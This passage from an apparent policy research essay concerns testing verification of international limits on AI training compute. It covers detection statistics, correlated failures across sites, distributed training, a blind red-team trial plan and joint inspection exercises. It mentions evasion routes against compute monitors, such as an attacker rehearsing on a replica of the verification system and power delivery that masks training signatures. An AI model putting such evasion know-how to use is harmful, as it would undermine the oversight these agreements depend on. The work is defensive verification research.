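The trial should also measure how often the verifier links sites that are not training a model together. For example, two companies might train separate models on the same day and use the same storage provider, or one site might send another a finished model. The estimate of total compute is also uncertain, and its error depends on whether the errors at each site are related. If the estimate at each of 20 equal sites is typically wrong by 20 per cent and the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel and the total is typically wrong by about 4.5 per cent (20/√20). If they all come from the same faulty calibration, the total is wrong by 20 per cent.

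A detector trial cannot establish a claim about a whole country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates accounting for the use of known data centres from showing that nobody has hidden data centres or large decentralised collections of chips. Its proposed sources of evidence include whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as well as instruments.

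Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for reaching conclusions about a whole country. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assesses each state's nuclear programme about once a year. The agency compares what the state reports with what inspectors collect and what it learns from other sources, such as news, scientific papers and other governments. A false declaration may therefore conflict with a shipment or a published paper even if no inspector visited the relevant building.

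Krawec considered which of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. A public database of relevant news, patents and chip shipments seemed highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Compulsory hardware inventories for data centres seemed much less feasible, because no international body has the power to demand them. The lack of inventories is a serious gap for the country claim, since about a hundred unregistered H100s could carry out a run at the strictest proposed limit, and news reports are unlikely to reveal so few chips.

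### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a detector catches the forbidden run in all of 30 blind trials, in which the people reading the instruments do not know what the chips are doing. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *m*)³⁰. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

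*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A detector that misses nothing in 30 trials could still have a miss rate of nearly 10 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. A single miss would raise that limit to about 15 per cent. Showing that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, at the same confidence, would take 299 trials without a miss. When there are many trials and no misses, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

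The formula assumes independent trials. Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 episodes of training, which by this formula limits the miss rate to 1.6 per cent. But the episodes came from seven recordings made on one chip on one day. If the monitor tends to succeed or fail for a whole recording at a time, the evidence is closer to seven successes out of seven, which allows a miss rate of up to 35 per cent. The data are not enough to determine where between these two figures the correct limit falls. None of the episodes came from an operator who adapted their methods to the monitor, so the data also don't show how well it would detect one.

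The simulated power meter shows the same problem. Kimpson and colleagues kept each run's basic step rate fixed for a day and divided the day into 288 windows. Under one disguise, the tracker detected almost every window of some runs, but only 8 to 20 per cent of the windows of other runs with a different step rate. Adding more windows from one run therefore improves the estimate for that run but gives little information about other runs.

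Independence matters even more when a run has several sites. If a detector has a 30 per cent chance of recognising the training at each site, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one detection at *N* monitored sites is

1 − 0.7ᴺ

With 20 sites this is 99.9 per cent, but it falls to 51 per cent if the verifier monitors only two of them. The calculation makes a weak detector look powerful against a widely spread run, but the sites in one run train the same model with the same software, often on the same chips.

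Data centres built to one design may share the same electrical equipment. Kimpson and colleagues found that a power delivery system that strongly suppressed power swings near the training run's cadence could cut detection by about half, and all of these data centres could have that problem without anyone intending it. Deliberate evasion could be a bigger problem. Cankaya points out that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica of the verification system and use only the methods that worked there, which would probably then work at every site.

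The following table compares three cases, all with an average detection rate of 30 per cent per site. In the middle row, half of all runs cannot be detected at any site, and each site has a 60 per cent chance of detecting any given run in the other half.

| How the sites are related | One monitored site | Two | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 51% | 99.9% |
| Half of all runs undetectable everywhere | 30% | 42% | 50% |
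| All sites succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A trial at one site cannot tell these cases apart, because they all look the same there. Researchers would have to run the same training at several sites at once and see whether the detectors miss it together.

Detecting one site is also far from enough to show that a run exceeded the compute limit. Suppose a run uses twice the limit, divided equally among 20 sites. If the verifier has an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting each site, it would flag six on average, which together account for only 60 per cent of the limit. It would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging the ten or more sites needed to reach the limit. Inspectors would have to use the first detections to find the other sites.

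Imperfect detection may still deter cheating. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography, under which an operator who wants to stay undetected will hold back if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

At a detection rate of 30 per cent, the loss from being caught must be more than about 3.3 times the gain from cheating to deter an operator. Deterrence works only if the operator also believes the detection rate is 30 per cent. The average rate does not deter an operator who has found a method that fools every monitor.

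False alarms also add up across sites. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per site in each reporting period, 1,000 compliant sites produce an average of one false alarm per period, or 52 a year if the period is a week. If one more site is breaking the rules and has a 30 per cent chance of being detected in each period, the verifier would expect 0.3 genuine alarms for every false one, so about three alarms in four would be false.

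To show that the false-alarm rate really is 0.1 per cent, a verifier would need about 3,000 independent site-periods of honest operation without a false alarm, or 58 sites for a year if the period is a week. Repeated weeks at one site aren't fully independent, so the real requirement is probably higher. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, 3 false alarms in 2,000 permitted days gave a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.44 per cent. Across 1,000 sites, that is between one false alarm every two days and more than four a day, if each day is a separate test. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms at a real facility could also be correlated, for example because of background activity that persists for weeks.

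### Whether pilots need distributed training

Companies already have lawful reasons to train across several sites, and a ban on large runs would give evaders a reason to do so too. Some existing tests exclude such runs by design. The simulated power meter, for example, is limited to synchronous training, so even if it worked perfectly on a real cluster, the result would not cover a run like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo.

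The argument is strongest for the run claim, because a test with one site cannot show whether a verifier would link sites correctly or whether its detectors would all fail for the same reason.

There are good practical objections to making every pilot distributed. The field is small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a shortage of staff and money, and reports on a workshop of about 40 people that it calls the first of its kind. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's top priorities for future work are more representative hardware and basic red-teaming. Both would improve the evidence for every claim, and a test at several sites would need the same engineers.

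Low-communication training can also produce a much worse model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a paper on training over ordinary internet connections, reports experiments with eight workers connected at 100 megabits per second. When the workers exchanged updates every 100 steps, their chips did useful work 36 per cent of the time. With exchanges every 1,000 steps, this rose to 85 per cent, but perplexity after 10 billion tokens rose from 18.65 to 28.17, a sign of a worse model. Douillard and colleagues found a much smaller decline in quality in 2023 over a similar range of intervals, so the size of the decline depends on the set-up.

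The penalty from distributing a training run makes hidden training less attractive but doesn't rule it out. A developer who would be caught training at a large data centre will weigh the drawbacks of a distributed run against having no model at all. But a poor enough model may not be dangerous. This is a reason to measure the quality of the models trained in a detection test. The bandwidth trial did not report model quality.

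The gap in compute is a stronger objection, but its strength depends on the legal limit. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. If a treaty set its limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, the most likely violators would be rich operators with very large sites, and a test on one large cluster would cover much of what a verifier needed to recognise. But training runs over the internet have already reached nearly half of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Distributed tests are therefore most urgent for proposals with the lowest limits.

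Some signatures, such as a chip's current, may also transfer without a new test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects verification to develop incrementally, starting with simpler techniques such as audit trails and self-reporting. A co-located pilot fits that sequence as long as its organisers claim only what they tested. Requiring several sites from the start could reduce the number of pilots.

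On balance, the testing requirement should depend on the claim, not on the pilot. Tests in one room can support a claim about chips. A claim about a site requires testing low-communication training if several islands could share the site, but the islands don't need to be far apart. A claim about a training run requires at least one test across several real sites, as does any general claim that a method would catch "frontier training".

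Renting four servers in different cities for a trial should not cost much more than renting four in one building. A test becomes expensive because of its scale, and testing a realistic claim about a site requires scale even if all the chips are in one place.

### A minimum test plan

Researchers can do some of the preparation at a single site. *ABC Gym* is an open-source library that simulates many training workers on a few chips, so researchers can compare training methods on one workstation. This helps them choose settings that still produce a decent model. It cannot provide realistic power readings, because the simulated workers share the same hardware.

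The experiments in *SPICE* (2026), which describes another low-communication method, come closer. Eight copies of the model each ran behind a separate virtual network connection, and software limited their traffic. In one test, two islands communicated freely for five minutes, then at 500 or 100 megabits per second for five minutes, then freely again. Updates that arrived too late did not count. A verifier could use this arrangement to measure how traffic changes when a link slows, before paying for distant sites.

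The next stage is a trial across real sites. The following minimum would support a modest run claim for small islands.

| Feature | Minimum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Four distant sites with at least two operators; two or three take part in each forbidden run | The remaining sites do unrelated work, which tests for false links |
| Islands | One eight-chip server per site | Matches the smallest participants in Covenant-72B |
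| Link speed | 40 megabits, 500 megabits and 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Covers Rahman's hidden sites, the tests in *SPICE* and Google's regional links |
| Synchronisation interval | 1, 24 and 500 steps | Compares ordinary training with low-communication methods |
| Compression | None and about a hundredfold | Fills a gap in the bandwidth trial |
| Asynchrony | Fixed rounds, and islands that run at their own speed, leave and rejoin | Tests whether detection depends on a shared rhythm |
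| Chips | Two types in one run, at least one not from Nvidia | Tests transfer to unfamiliar hardware |
| Forbidden work | Pre-training, full fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning | Each sends different data |
| Permitted work | Live and bulk inference, model loading, non-AI programs and declared small training runs | Measures false alarms |
| Blind tests | 30 forbidden and 30 permitted periods of a day each | Allows a first estimate of both error rates |
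| Coverage | One participating site without instruments in a third of the forbidden runs | Measures what the verifier can infer from part of a run |

Some combinations are unworkable. For example, ordinary training with an exchange at every step would make almost no progress over the slowest link. The workable combinations still far outnumber 30, so spreading the blind runs evenly among them would give weak evidence about each. Even with three successes out of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 63 per cent.

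The trial should therefore begin with an open search, in which everyone knows what is running. Researchers would try many settings and identify those that the instruments handled worst. An independent red team would then draw most of the 30 blind runs from these settings, without telling the people who read the instruments. This would give the miss rate on difficult runs, which is what a verifier needs to know. The team should choose the number of runs in advance and report them all, including technical failures.

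A forbidden run should count as a red-team win only if its model comes close in quality to one from an ordinary reference run with a similar amount of compute. Otherwise the red team could win with training that achieved nothing. The organisers would have to agree beforehand on how large a gap in quality to allow, and record how much extra compute the forbidden run needed.

If exchanges happen every 500 steps and each step takes ten seconds, there are about 17 exchanges a day, enough for a verifier to look for a pattern. The blind part of the trial would use 32 chips for 60 days, around a tenth of the chip time that went into Covenant-72B, so a research institute or a large company could run it. The search beforehand would require additional chip time.

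The instruments at all the sites need a common clock, and the verifier should record power, chip current and network traffic together. The results should then keep the claims separate:

- How often did each instrument recognise training on a chip or at a site?
- How often did instruments at different sites fail together?
- How often did the verifier link the right sites, and how often the wrong ones?
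- How far was the estimate of total compute from the true figure?
- How many false alarms occurred per site per day?

Thirty permitted days across four sites provide 120 site-days. Even if there were no false alarms, the trial could only show that the false-alarm rate is below about 2.5 per cent per site per day, and only if the days were independent. The trial could find a serious false-alarm problem but couldn't establish a rate as low as 0.1 per cent. Establishing that would require much longer recordings at ordinary data centres, where no activity needs to be staged.

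Four servers also can't show how a meter at a building's entrance would perform. Companies that already train across several data centres could let a verifier install meters during a lawful run. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary commitments by companies as one way to start pilots, and define large-scale computing as thousands of chips used for several months. Recordings from such a run would reach that scale with little extra computing. But the operator would know about the meters, so the recordings would provide evidence about ordinary signatures and not about evasion.

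### From pilots to joint exercises

Several groups have proposed facilities where rival states could check each other's claims. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, recommends installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and creating a mutually verified data centre for confidential calculations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes with government AI safety institutes, and for red-teaming by companies and intelligence agencies.

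There seems to be no published account of inspectors from two governments jointly checking what a set of AI chips was doing. The United States and Britain agreed in 2024 to carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. That kind of test examines what a finished model can do and does not involve counting chips or working out what they were used for.

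Participants in Cankaya's workshop discussed small demonstrations of network taps and secure verification clusters, built from off-the-shelf parts, but were still deciding on a plan. They also found almost no researchers in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties, which would make it hard to staff an early exercise between the two leading AI powers.

Two allied governments could start a trial sooner. One would host it at four sites but declare only three. Inspectors from the other would receive the host's chip records, visit the declared sites and read the instruments, while a red team ran permitted or forbidden work. The governments would then swap roles. They would learn the detection rates, how much access each side was willing to give and how long an inspection took.

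The exercise should include some innocent faults. As Cankaya argues, a verifier who treats every fault as cheating could destroy the agreement with false accusations, but if operators can blame every alarm on a fault, the alarms will not deter anyone. The organisers could plant a few known faults among the forbidden runs and record how often the inspectors correctly identified the cause and how much confidential information the host had to reveal in the process.

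The undeclared site would test the country claim on a small scale. Inspectors would have to find it using purchase records, power contracts, interviews and traffic at the declared sites. The organisers could count how many unrelated buildings the inspectors asked to enter before they found the right one. One hidden server in a friendly country is much easier to arrange than a secret national project, and the staff have no reason to fear punishment if they talk. A failed search would therefore be a bad sign, but a successful one would be only weak evidence that inspectors could find chips a government was determined to hide.
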